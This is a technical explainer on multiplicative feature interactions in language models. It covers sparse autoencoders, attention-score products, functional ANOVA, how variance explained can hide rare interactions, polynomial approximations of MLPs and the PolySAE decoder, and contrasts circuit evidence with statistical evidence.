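# Multiplicative feature interactions in language models, and how circuit evidence for them differs from statistical evidence

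## Features, interactions and two kinds of evidence

A large language model converts a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into long lists of numbers, which it uses to predict the next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, describe these numbers in terms of features. A feature is a property of the text, such as "this is a person's name", that can be present to different degrees. Knowing what each feature does on its own is enough to predict the model's behavior only if the features' effects add together. Two features *interact* when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The interaction is *multiplicative* when that difference is proportional to the product of the two features' strengths.

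Researchers look for such interactions in two ways. Some measure how well a formula with interaction terms accounts for a model's activity or behaviour, averaged over many cases. Others choose particular features, trace where in the model they combine, and alter them to see whether the output changes as expected.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads that vector through a linear map and adds its output back to it. Bau Lab, in its course notes, credits this idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer is either a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes information within one position, or an attention layer, which moves information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, *Tracing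 Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025).

An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. An attention layer contains several heads. Each head scores the current position against itself and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The heads work independently, and each adds its result to the residual stream, a simple structure that is hard to see in the usual notation (McCormick, 2025). At the end, the model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities.

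Single neurons are poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) start from one proposed explanation, called *superposition*. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more properties than it has dimensions, so it gives each property a direction in activation space rather than its own neuron. A *feature* is such a direction, together with an activation that measures how strongly it is present on a given token.

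A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns these directions. It encodes a vector *x* from inside the model as a long list of activations zᵢ, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant. Training penalises error in the rebuilt vector and the use of many features at once. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires only on apostrophes. Subtracting it from the residual stream mainly lowered the logit for "s", the token that follows an apostrophe in a possessive.

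Transcoders and crosscoders are relatives of the SAE. A *transcoder* predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. A *crosscoder* rebuilds the activations of several layers from one shared set of features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), which they called a preliminary note. Crosscoders may not be very good at finding features that really span layers, since the ICML 2026 paper *fmxcoders* reports that in standard crosscoders only one or two layers effectively drive each feature, on average.

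A *circuit* is a set of features or components, together with their connections, that is claimed to carry out a particular computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a simple one in *Circuit Tracing*, where an 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that favour the names of sports in general, and another runs from "Michael Jordan" to features related to basketball. They tested this by *intervention*, which means setting, scaling or replacing an activation inside the model and observing the effect. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a smaller effect on the other group, as expected for two parallel paths.

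### Measuring an interaction

Parallel paths can still interact at the point where they meet. Finding out takes four runs of the model. Let F be some number that the model produces, say one logit, and measure it with both features present, with each alone, and with neither:

interaction = F(both) − F(first) − F(second) + F(neither)

Suppose the logit is 0 with neither feature, 1 with the first alone, 1 with the second alone, and 4 with both. Each feature alone raises the logit by 1, so addition predicts a logit of 2 with both. The interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2.

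For three features the same alternating pattern of signs gives the third-order interaction:

F(1,2,3) − F(1,2) − F(1,3) − F(2,3) + F(1) + F(2) + F(3) − F(none)

Suppose the logit is 0 with none of the three features present, 1 with any one, 2 with any pair and 5 with all three. With the third feature off, the interaction of the first two is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so they look additive, and the same holds for every other pair. With the third feature on, the interaction of the first two is 5 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 2. The third-order interaction is the difference between these two values, 2 − 0 = 2. A pair's interaction can therefore depend on what else is present, and researchers have to decide how to handle this. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) gives the alternating sum for any number of features and averages the pair's interaction over the different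 backgrounds. In this example, the average would be 1 if the third feature were present half the time.

A non-zero interaction need not be a multiplicative one. If the output has the form

F = c + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₁₂a₁a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations, then the four-run formula returns exactly w₁₂a₁a₂, and doubling both activations makes it four times as large. Compare a threshold unit that outputs a₁ + a₂ − 1 when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. With both activations at 1 the interaction is 1. With both at 2 it is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0, still 1. Four measurements at a single strength can't tell these cases apart, so a claim that two features *multiply* needs either several strengths or a look at the component that combines them.

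The measured interaction also depends on the choice of F, even when nothing inside the model changes. Logits of 0, 1, 1 and 2 have no interaction, but their exponentials (1, 2.7, 2.7 and 7.4) have an interaction of about 3. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, begins by computing these exponentials.

### Where features can combine non-additively

If a transformer consisted only of linear maps and additions, every interaction measured on its logits would be zero. Interactions can be nonzero because a few of its components are nonlinear.

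The clearest multiplicative interaction is in the attention score. A head computes this score from the residual stream vectors at two positions, the *query* position (which attends) and the *key* position (which is attended to), and the score is linear in each vector. Kamath and colleagues write both vectors as sums of features. Apart from terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture, the score is then a sum over pairs of features, where each term is the query-side feature's activation times the key-side feature's activation times a fixed number from the head's weights. The interaction is therefore multiplicative by construction, but only in the score. The attention weight computed from that score also depends on the scores for other key positions, so a feature at a third position can change it.

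The head then forms a second product by multiplying its attention weight by the information (the *value*) it carries over from the key position. Kamath and colleagues' formula for a head's contribution to one feature's influence on a later one includes both the source feature's activation and the attention weight as factors. Since the weight itself depends on query-side and key-side features, a single effect can involve at least three features.

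Many recent models also use gated MLPs, in which the layer computes two linear maps of its input and multiplies them element by element, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. (A *bilinear layer* keeps the multiplication and drops the nonlinear function, which makes its interactions readable from its weights.)

Ordinary MLPs contain no explicit product, but the function they apply to each neuron can partly substitute for one. A common choice is ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero, much like the threshold unit above. Ameisen and colleagues use addition to show the limits of a single such step. Suppose a unit should fire only when two digits sum to 5. Its input before the threshold is a sum of one contribution from each digit, so the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the first two inputs are positive,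 at least one of the other two must be as well, and the unit fires on a wrong sum. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, they found intermediate features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Later features assemble the sum from these.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only about 30% of the total feature input to an MLP neuron. Features therefore have plenty of opportunity to interact at the same neuron, but this doesn't show how much they do, because a ReLU neuron behaves linearly as long as its input stays on the same side of its threshold.

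Before each layer, a transformer typically normalises the residual stream vector, rescaling it by its overall size. Every active feature affects that size, so each one slightly changes how strongly all the others appear in the layer's input.

### Why the additive decoder is a problem

An SAE, the standard tool for finding features, rebuilds every vector as a weighted sum, so a feature contributes in the same direction whatever else is active. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with the word "Starbucks". An SAE could represent it by activating a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature, but the result would look the same as for a passage that merely mentions a star and some coffee. It could instead use a separate "Starbucks" feature, but then nothing in the SAE would connect the company's name to its parts. Koromilas and colleagues accept that a large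 enough dictionary of such features rebuilds activations well and supports interventions, but they argue that it hides how the model puts the meaning together. They propose a decoder that also includes products of two or three feature activations.

Ma and colleagues separately note that even if the weighted sum described the vector perfectly, later layers could still make the features reinforce or suppress one another. Additive effects are guaranteed only if, over the range of vectors tested, the rest of the computation amounts to a constant plus a weighted sum of the vector's entries. So addition can fail in the description of an activation or in what the model later does with it, and evidence about one does not settle the other.

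### Variance explained

The usual score for an additive description, or for one with interaction terms, is *variance explained*, written R². For vectors x, approximations x̂ and the average vector x̄, it is

R² = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

with both sums running over the same set of cases. The fraction on the right is the share of variation that the approximation misses. An approximation that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

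A percentage of explained variance means little unless the reader knows what varies and over which cases. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, report about 87% for crosscoders on small five-layer models. This figure measures how well a weighted sum of features reconstructs the models' internal activations. The remaining 13% could come from interactions or from features that the crosscoder never learned, and the figure doesn't distinguish between them.

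Ma and colleagues apply the same idea to behaviour. For one prompt, they take the 16 most active SAE features, keep or remove them in 384 randomly sampled combinations, and score the model's behaviour each time. They fit a formula for the score to 256 of these combinations and test it on the other 128. The variation in the score comes from the choice of features rather than the text. If a formula with only individual effects leaves 5% of the variance in the score unexplained, those effects account for the other 95%.

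### What each kind of evidence claims

For subject–verb agreement in the model Mistral-7B, Ma and colleagues found a median unexplained share of about 0.022, so individual effects covered roughly 98% of the variation. This is *statistical evidence* about the interactions as a group. It leaves about 2% of the variation for interactions of every order among these 16 features combined. Sixteen features form 120 pairs, and the figure would be the same whether one pair was responsible or all 120 contributed a little. The figure also doesn't identify an attention head or an MLP layer where the features are combined.

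*Circuit evidence* supports a different kind of claim, that particular features combine at a particular place in the model and have a particular effect. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". They broke down the attention scores and concluded that the heads responsible attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. They then scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only where those features enter the scores of the selected heads (roughly 3–10% of all heads in the model). After this change, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names. This is good evidence that the key-side features matter in those heads for this prompt. However, the experiment changed only one side of the query-key pair.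 We know that the two sides multiply from the formula for attention scores, not from the experiment, and how common the mechanism is in other text remains open.

Circuit studies also report numbers. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of their 18-layer model with transcoder features, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of a set of prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. They also used their traced graphs to predict the influence of one feature on another, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between these predictions and the measured effect of removing the first feature. Both figures are averages that help a reader judge how far to trust the method, but support for any one circuit still has to come from experiments on that circuit.

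Statistical evidence can also come from interventions, so intervention doesn't distinguish the two kinds of evidence. Ma and colleagues intervene hundreds of times on every prompt and use the results to estimate a share of variance. A better fit doesn't turn statistical evidence into circuit evidence either. Ameisen and colleagues say that even if their transcoder had zero reconstruction error on its training data, it might have learned a fundamentally different function from the model's, and that the difference could appear only on unfamiliar inputs.

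## Why variance explained can miss or misplace an interaction

Variance explained is an average, so common cases dominate it. SAE features are rarely active, and a given pair is active together even more rarely, so a strong interaction can account for very little of the variance. Part of an interaction can also be counted as separate effects of the two features. Functions small enough to work out by hand show both problems.

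### Main effects and interactions

The standard way to divide up the variance is the *functional ANOVA* (short for analysis of variance), or Hoeffding decomposition, which Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948 for independent inputs. For two features a and b it splits a function into four parts:

f(a, b) = f₀ + f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)

Here f₀ is the average output. The *main effect* f₁(a) is the average output at a given value of a, minus f₀, and f₂(b) is the same for b. The interaction f₁₂ is whatever remains. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes this remainder as variance in the output that no smaller set of features can explain. If a and b are independent, the parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f and each part has a definite share of it.

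Suppose each feature is 1 (active) with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and f = w₁a + w₂b + w₁₂ab. Writing a as p + (a − p), doing the same for b, and multiplying out gives

variance of the main effects = p(1 − p) × [(w₁ + w₁₂p)² + (w₂ + w₁₂p)²]

variance of the interaction = w₁₂² × p²(1 − p)²

The product's coefficient w₁₂ appears in both lines because switching a on adds w₁₂ whenever b is active, which on average looks like an effect of a alone. The interaction's variance has the factor p(1 − p) squared, while the main effects' variances have it only once, so the interaction's variance shrinks much faster as features become rare.

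### A large interaction with a tiny share

If a and b are independent binary features, each active with probability p = 0.01, the main effects of f = a + b + ab have a variance of about 0.0202. The interaction has a variance of about 0.000098, which is 0.48% of the total. Yet when both features are active, the product contributes 1 to an output of 3, and the best additive fit predicts 2.02. Both are active on an average of one token in 10,000, and these tokens account for 98% of the fit's squared error.

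If p rises to 0.5 and the function stays the same, the interaction's share becomes 5.3%, eleven times as large. Geneticists know this problem from studying interactions between genes, which they call *epistasis*. *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics* points out that the variance due to epistasis depends on how common each gene variant is, while the way the genes act does not.

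Psychologists were puzzled that interactions turned up regularly in experiments but hardly ever in field studies. McClelland and Judd (1993), in *Statistical Difficulties of Detecting Interactions and Moderator Effects*, simulated both kinds of study with the same formula, y = x + z + xz plus noise, and 100 observations per study. Their experiments used equal numbers of +1s and −1s for x and z. Their field studies drew both values from a bell curve centered on 0, so most values were small. The average estimate of the product's coefficient was 0.98 in both cases, close to the true value of 1. But the product explained a median of 5.7% of the variation left over after x and z in the experiments, and only 0.9% in the field studies. A standard significance test detected the interaction in 74% of the experiments and 9% of the field studies.

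Studying a language model on ordinary text is like the field study. If a researcher instead switches two features on and off at random, each on half the time, the variance of the interaction in the example above is 0.0625, about 640 times its value at p = 0.01.

The score also depends on how explained variance is defined. StefanHex warns in a forum post that people use different definitions, and discusses code that divides each token's error by that token's own variation before averaging. The definition in the previous section divides total error by total variation. For the function above, averaging the ratios would reduce the unexplained share from 0.48% to about 0.004%.

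A network can also compute a property reliably while giving it little variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to make two independent yes/no classifications, one easy (linear in the inputs) and one hard (highly nonlinear). The network got both right on every held-out example, but in its last hidden layer the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap. SAEs learn by minimising squared error. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), that objective favours high-variance features and may neglect others that are important to the computation. Any feature the SAE doesn't learn will also be missing from the interaction terms.

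### A product that looks additive

Now take f = ab with p = 0.5. Neither feature has any effect alone. The best additive fit is −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, which predicts −0.25 with neither feature, 0.25 with either one and 0.75 with both. The true values are 0, 0 and 1. The fit is off by 0.25 in every case but still explains two thirds of the variance.

For this function the additive share is 2p/(1 + p), which is 95% at p = 0.9 and only 2% at p = 0.01. So rarity alone doesn't hide an interaction. In a + b + ab, the product accounts for almost none of the variance because a and b also have their own effects, which occur far more often.

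The same arithmetic underlies a long argument in genetics. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, found that additive variance typically makes up over half of genetic variance, and often close to 100%. They also gave theoretical reasons to expect this even where genes have non-additive effects. Huang and Mackay (2016), in *Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, accept that additive variance is usually large but reject the inference that interactions between genes are therefore unimportant. The usual method fits additive terms first and attributes only the remaining variance to interactions. They reversed the order, using a coding of the genes designed for interactions. In human height data, with genetic variants paired at random, that coding explained more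 of the variance than the additive one. The usual reasoning would then imply that additive effects are unimportant, an inference Huang and Mackay also reject.

 The same caution should apply to features in a language model.

The result changes again if the features take the values −1 and +1. Call them s and t, let each value be equally likely, and take f = st. Whatever s is, the average of st over t is zero, and the same holds the other way round. Both main effects vanish and an additive fit explains none of the variance. The on/off product differs because, with a = (1 + s)/2 and b = (1 + t)/2,

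ab = (1 + s + t + st)/4

The terms in s, t and st have equal variances, and two of the three are main effects. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) gives the general rule that a product is a pure interaction only if the two features are uncorrelated and average zero. SAE activations are normally zero or positive, so their averages are above zero and a product of two independent ones always contains main effects.

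Lengerich and colleagues show that shifting the zero points of two multiplied variables changes the coefficients of their separate effects but not the predictions. For instance, a + b + ab equals (1 + a)(1 + b) − 1, which has no separate terms for 1 + a and 1 + b. Saying that the product supplies a third of the output therefore assumes that "feature absent" is the right zero point. That seems reasonable for SAE features, but it is still a choice. The coefficient of the product is 1 in both forms, and so is the result of the four-run formula.

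### Product, threshold or minimum

The product and the threshold unit from the previous section have a third rival, the minimum min(a, b). All three agree on on/off data, however many tokens a researcher collects. With both activations at the strength shown, the four-run interaction is:

| Function | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(a, b) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

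The formula c + w₁a + w₂b + w₁₂ab fits any function of two on/off features perfectly, because it has four coefficients for the four combinations of values. A good fit with a product term is therefore guaranteed and doesn't show whether the network multiplies. Lengerich and colleagues make a similar point about AND and OR. When the four combinations are equally common, both functions have the same main effects, and their interactions differ only in sign.

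Even with graded activations, a formula with a product term can closely fit a function that contains no product. Suppose a and b are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best formula with a product term explains 93% of the variance in each of min(a, b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), though neither function multiplies its inputs. A high R² for a formula with products is evidence that products approximate the function well over that range.

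### Correlated features

Features in real text are rarely independent. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, extend the decomposition to on/off inputs with any pattern of correlation. They require each interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features. If every combination of features sometimes occurs, this condition gives a unique answer. For two features, it implies

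variance of the interaction = I² / (1/P₁₁ + 1/P₁₀ + 1/P₀₁ + 1/P₀₀)

where I is the result of the four-run formula and the P's are the probabilities of both features, only the first, only the second, and neither. The rarest combination has the largest reciprocal, so it does most to limit the interaction's variance.

In the earlier example, a + b + ab, each feature is active on 1% of tokens. If the other feature is also active 90% of those times, the interaction still accounts for only about 0.6% of the variance, even though the features usually activate together. The additive fit now predicts 2.95 when both are active, very close to the true 3. Its largest errors are now on tokens with only one active feature, where it predicts 1.47 instead of 1. Each feature's coefficient includes nearly half of the interaction, so someone reading the coefficients would overestimate the effect of either feature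 alone by almost 50%.

If some combination never occurs, the formula fails because one of the probabilities is zero. Suppose a feature for names of aunts and uncles is active only where a more general feature for names is active. If both features are on/off, their product equals the narrower feature on every token, so no amount of text can show whether the model multiplies the two or just uses the narrower one. Ferrere and colleagues think missing combinations are arguably the most common situation in practice, and say there is no canonical way to split the function in that situation. They offer a regression that penalises large coefficients and favours formulas with few terms, which they call a heuristic. An intervention can create the missing combination, though it may never have occurred in training.

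When features are correlated, the main effects of a and b can be correlated with each other, and so can the interactions of different pairs, even if every combination occurs. The condition doesn't prevent this. The variances of these terms then don't add up to the total, so a statement such as "this pair accounts for 1% of the variance" has no single meaning.

### The scale of the output

Exponentials can turn additive effects into an interaction. Suppose a model chooses between two next tokens, and two features each raise the first token's logit by 2 relative to the second's. These effects add in logits, so they multiply in odds (the first token's probability divided by the second's).

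On the probability scale, even the sign of the interaction can depend on where the logit starts. If it starts at −4, the first token's probability is 0.02 with neither feature, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both, which is an interaction of +0.28. If it starts at 0, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, and the interaction is −0.28. Each feature adds 2 to the logit in both cases, but the features appear to reinforce each other in the first and to be partly redundant in the second.

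Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for psychology experiments that measure the probability of a response. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, return to his argument that a change of scale can remove any noncrossover interaction. In a crossover interaction, the second feature reverses the direction of the first one's effect. The interaction in a + b + ab is removable, because adding 1 and taking the logarithm gives log(1 + a) + log(1 + b), which is additive. The product st is a crossover that no increasing change of scale can remove, because raising s raises the output when t = +1 and lowers it when t = −1.

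*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured interactions between pairs of input tokens in GPT-2 and BERT after applying softmax to the logits, to make different examples comparable. But a model with perfectly additive logits would also show interactions on this measure. Logits are the better scale for testing whether the layers before the softmax combine features non-additively. For a claim about one attention head or MLP neuron, it makes more sense to measure that component's output.

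### The choice of features

An interaction is always between particular features, and a different set of features can make it vanish. The identity

ab = ((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)²

rewrites a product as a difference of two squares. If the features are u = (a + b)/2 and v = (a − b)/2 instead of a and b, the function is u² − v². That is one function of u plus one function of v, with no interaction between them. The reverse also happens: the square of a single feature u contains the product ab when someone describes it in terms of a and b.

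Rotation can remove the cross terms between any number of features. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) approximates MLP layers with quadratic formulas and uses eigendecomposition to interpret them. Eigendecomposition rewrites the quadratic part of any one output as a weighted sum of squares along different directions, with no cross terms. Different outputs generally need different directions, so one rotation usually won't remove every interaction in a layer.

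Koromilas and colleagues' "Starbucks" example has the same ambiguity, because a dedicated "Starbucks" feature and a product of "star" and "coffee" could explain the same amount of variance. To prefer one account, a researcher needs a reason to think the model uses the features in it, for example that changing them has specific and predictable effects.

### Where variance explained is the right measure

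Variance explained suits the many questions that are about average behavior. If someone wants to replace a whole layer with a simpler formula, the unexplained variance measures how much of the layer's output the formula loses on typical text. It can also cap how much of the variance any one interaction explains. In Ma and colleagues' test of subject–verb agreement, individual effects left 2% of the variance unexplained, so if the features are independent, no single pair's interaction can account for more than that 2%.

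A large share of unexplained variance is also informative. Ferrere and colleagues trained a neural network on a dataset of protein variants and fitted its predictions with main effects and pairwise interactions. The fit explained 66% of the variance. The penalty in their regression may account for some of the remaining third, but there is good reason to doubt that main effects and pairwise interactions fully describe the network's predictions.

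The budget also limits how often the formula can be badly wrong. If a share ε of the variance is unexplained, the error can exceed k standard deviations of the output on at most ε/k² of tokens. With 2% unexplained, at most 2% of tokens can have an error above one standard deviation. Rare errors can still be very large. In the example with a + b + ab and p = 0.01, the additive fit misses by nearly seven standard deviations when both features are active. This happens on one token in 10,000, just under the bound of about one in 9,800.

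One remedy is to look only at tokens where both features are active. *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris) defines an interaction term for a single input, so averaging doesn't hide interactions on rare inputs. For a product of independent features, this term multiplies the two features' deviations from their means. In the example it equals 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98, which is the amount the additive fit missed. The paper also points out that leaving interactions unmeasured amounts to assuming they are zero.

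For on/off features, R² on the jointly active tokens is undefined in this example because the output is always 3 and there is no variance to explain, so the useful measure is the size of the error. With graded activations, the additive formula has to be fitted on tokens where the features appear separately. If a researcher refits it on the jointly active tokens, and both activations happen to be spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 there, the new additive fit explains 96% of the variance of a pure product, and R² again misses almost all of the interaction.

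Data on joint activations is also scarce. If two independent features are each active on 1% of tokens, a million tokens contain about 100 joint activations. That may be enough to study one pair, but a dictionary of 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs. Testing them all would produce many false positives, so researchers need another basis for choosing which pairs to examine.

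## Evidence from how well polynomials fit

A direct way to look for products is to replace part of a model with a polynomial and measure the error. A degree-one polynomial is a weighted sum of its inputs. A degree-two polynomial adds the square of each input and the product of each pair. If degree two fits much better, that part of the model is not linear, although the improvement may come from the squares rather than the products.

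### A trained layer as a polynomial

Belrose and Rigg derive such replacements for an MLP with a single hidden layer. For a linear formula g(x) = α + βx, ordinary least squares gives

β = Cov(f(x), x) Cov(x)⁻¹

where f is the network, and α makes the two averages match. A researcher would normally estimate these covariances from data. Belrose and Rigg instead assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with a known mean and covariance, which lets them calculate the averages exactly. The fit then depends on the network's weights and on only the broadest statistics of the data. For the quadratic formula, they treat every square and every product of two inputs as an additional input and solve the same least-squares problem again.

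With ReLU neurons and a single Gaussian, the linear fit replaces each neuron's output with its input multiplied by the fraction of cases in which the neuron is active, plus a constant. The quadratic fit adds a multiple of the squared distance between the neuron's input and its mean, and that multiple is larger the more often the input falls near the threshold. Because the neuron's input is a weighted sum, squaring it adds products of the summed terms to the formula, even though the neuron itself doesn't multiply those terms together.

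The threshold's position strongly affects the score. Take a neuron whose input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it is active half the time. The best linear formula explains 73% of the variance in its output, and the best quadratic formula explains 97%. If the mean is −2 instead, with nothing else changed, the neuron is active in about 2% of cases, and the two figures fall to 9% and 35%.

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network that classifies 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They saved copies of the network during training and fitted both formulas to each copy. Between about 500 and 1,000 training steps, the share of variance left unexplained by the linear formula began to rise sharply, and it kept rising until about step 4,000. The share left unexplained by the quadratic formula stayed nearly constant over the same period, and at the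 end of training that formula still explained over 95% of the variance. Belrose and Rigg call this a "quadratic phase", in which the network learns to use second-order statistics of the images.

The rise in the linear error is good evidence that the network became less linear as it trained. I would put less weight on the 95%, because one ReLU neuron with its threshold in the middle of its range reaches 97%. The score also comes from artificial samples, which Belrose and Rigg drew from a mixture of Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the ten digit classes, though people find it hard to tell such samples from real MNIST images.

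The quadratic fit wasn't exact either. An image with 784 pixels has 307,720 squares and pairwise products, and their covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries, too many to fit on the graphics card. Belrose and Rigg therefore started from the exact solution for a simpler Gaussian and improved it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. This should get close to the best quadratic formula, because any local optimum of the problem is also a global one, but it left visible noise in the results.

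The unexplained variance of both formulas fell during the first few hundred training steps, as if the network were becoming simpler before it became more complex. That drop disappears when Belrose and Rigg compare the network's predictions with those of the formulas using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The later rise in the linear formula's error appears on both measures.

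They also tested whether the linear formula identifies parts of the image that the network uses. They removed the formula's ten directions in pixel space from the test images, starting with the most important. The network's accuracy fell below 50% after four directions were removed and was close to chance after all ten, although people could still read the digits. This intervention on the real network supports the linear formula well, but it doesn't test any product term, since all ten directions come from the linear part.

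Belrose and Rigg suggest using the method on the MLP layers of transformers but leave that to future work. The number of terms shouldn't be a new obstacle for a small model, since the residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, about as many as an MNIST image has pixels. The Gaussian assumption looks more doubtful. If a residual stream vector is the sum of a few active features out of many thousands, the tokens on which two particular features are both active will have very little influence on a Gaussian fit. Neurons that rarely fire would also lower the quadratic score, as in the example above, even without higher-order interactions between features.

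### Adding products to a sparse autoencoder

The PolySAE of Koromilas and colleagues uses a polynomial differently. It leaves the language model alone and puts the products into the formula that rebuilds its activations. The encoder is the usual one: multiply the activation vector by a matrix, apply ReLU and keep only the largest values. The decoder then computes

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ

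PolySAE gives each feature i a direction aᵢ, each pair of features a direction bᵢⱼ, and each triple a direction cᵢⱼₖ. The learned numbers λ₂ and λ₃ scale the second-order (pair) and third-order (triple) parts. If both are zero, PolySAE is an ordinary SAE.

With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, far too many for each to have a separately learned direction. PolySAE gives each feature a short list of numbers instead, 64 of them in the version for GPT-2 Small. For each position r in the list, the decoder multiplies every active feature by its r-th number, adds up the results and squares the sum. That square sets the strength of one learned direction cᵣ. Multiplying out the square gives the direction for a pair:

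bᵢⱼ = Σᵣ uᵢᵣuⱼᵣcᵣ

where uᵢᵣ is the r-th number of feature i. The third-order part cubes the sums instead of squaring them. All three parts of the decoder share one projection matrix U, whose columns training keeps perpendicular and of equal length, and the linear part uses more of these columns than the others do. For GPT-2 Small, the extra terms add about 3% to the number of parameters.

This saving makes the products harder to interpret. All 134 million pairs share 64 directions, so even two features that never occur together get a coefficient, as a by-product of their interactions with other features. The squared sums also contain zᵢ², the square of a single feature's activation. A PolySAE can use these terms to make one feature's effect grow faster or slower than its activation, without any interaction between features.

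Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs and ordinary SAEs on one layer each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. They used three methods of enforcing sparsity on each model, which gives twelve comparisons. TopK keeps the 64 largest activations on each token, BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

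They tested the features on six text classification tasks, such as identifying a programming language or the sentiment of a review. For each class, they picked the feature whose average activation differed most between texts inside and outside the class, and trained a simple classifier on that feature alone. They scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. They also report how much the score rises when the classifier can use five features. The table combines these results for each model. Its second column counts the sparsity methods for which PolySAE's reconstruction error was lower, equal or higher than the ordinary SAE's, and the other two give PolySAE's average lead in F1 points.

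| Model | Error lower / equal / higher | F1 lead, one feature | F1 lead, five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1 / 0 / 2 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 0 / 1 / 2 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 / 0 / 2 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

Reconstruction error was higher with PolySAE in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three, and equal to two decimal places in the other two. All three improvements came with Matryoshka. The differences are small, and Koromilas and colleagues describe the errors as comparable. They also put the rebuilt activations back into the language model and measured how much of its predictive performance remained. The two kinds of autoencoder differed by at most 0.003 on this measure.

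### Whether the products explain the gains

An ordinary SAE is a special case of PolySAE, so with ideal training the best PolySAE should reconstruct its training data at least as well. If ordinary SAEs were missing a large part of these activations that products could capture, adding products should have reduced the error, but mostly it didn't. This isn't evidence that the model lacks products, because an ordinary SAE can give common combinations their own features, as in the "Starbucks" example.

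Koromilas and colleagues base their argument on the features instead. With one feature, the average lead is a large 8.3 points. However, the classifier uses the activations zᵢ, which the encoder computes before any multiplication. So the score measures an indirect effect of the polynomial decoder, which changes the features the encoder learns during training. These features may well be better because, as Koromilas and colleagues argue, the product terms absorb variation that depends on context, which lets each feature keep one meaning.

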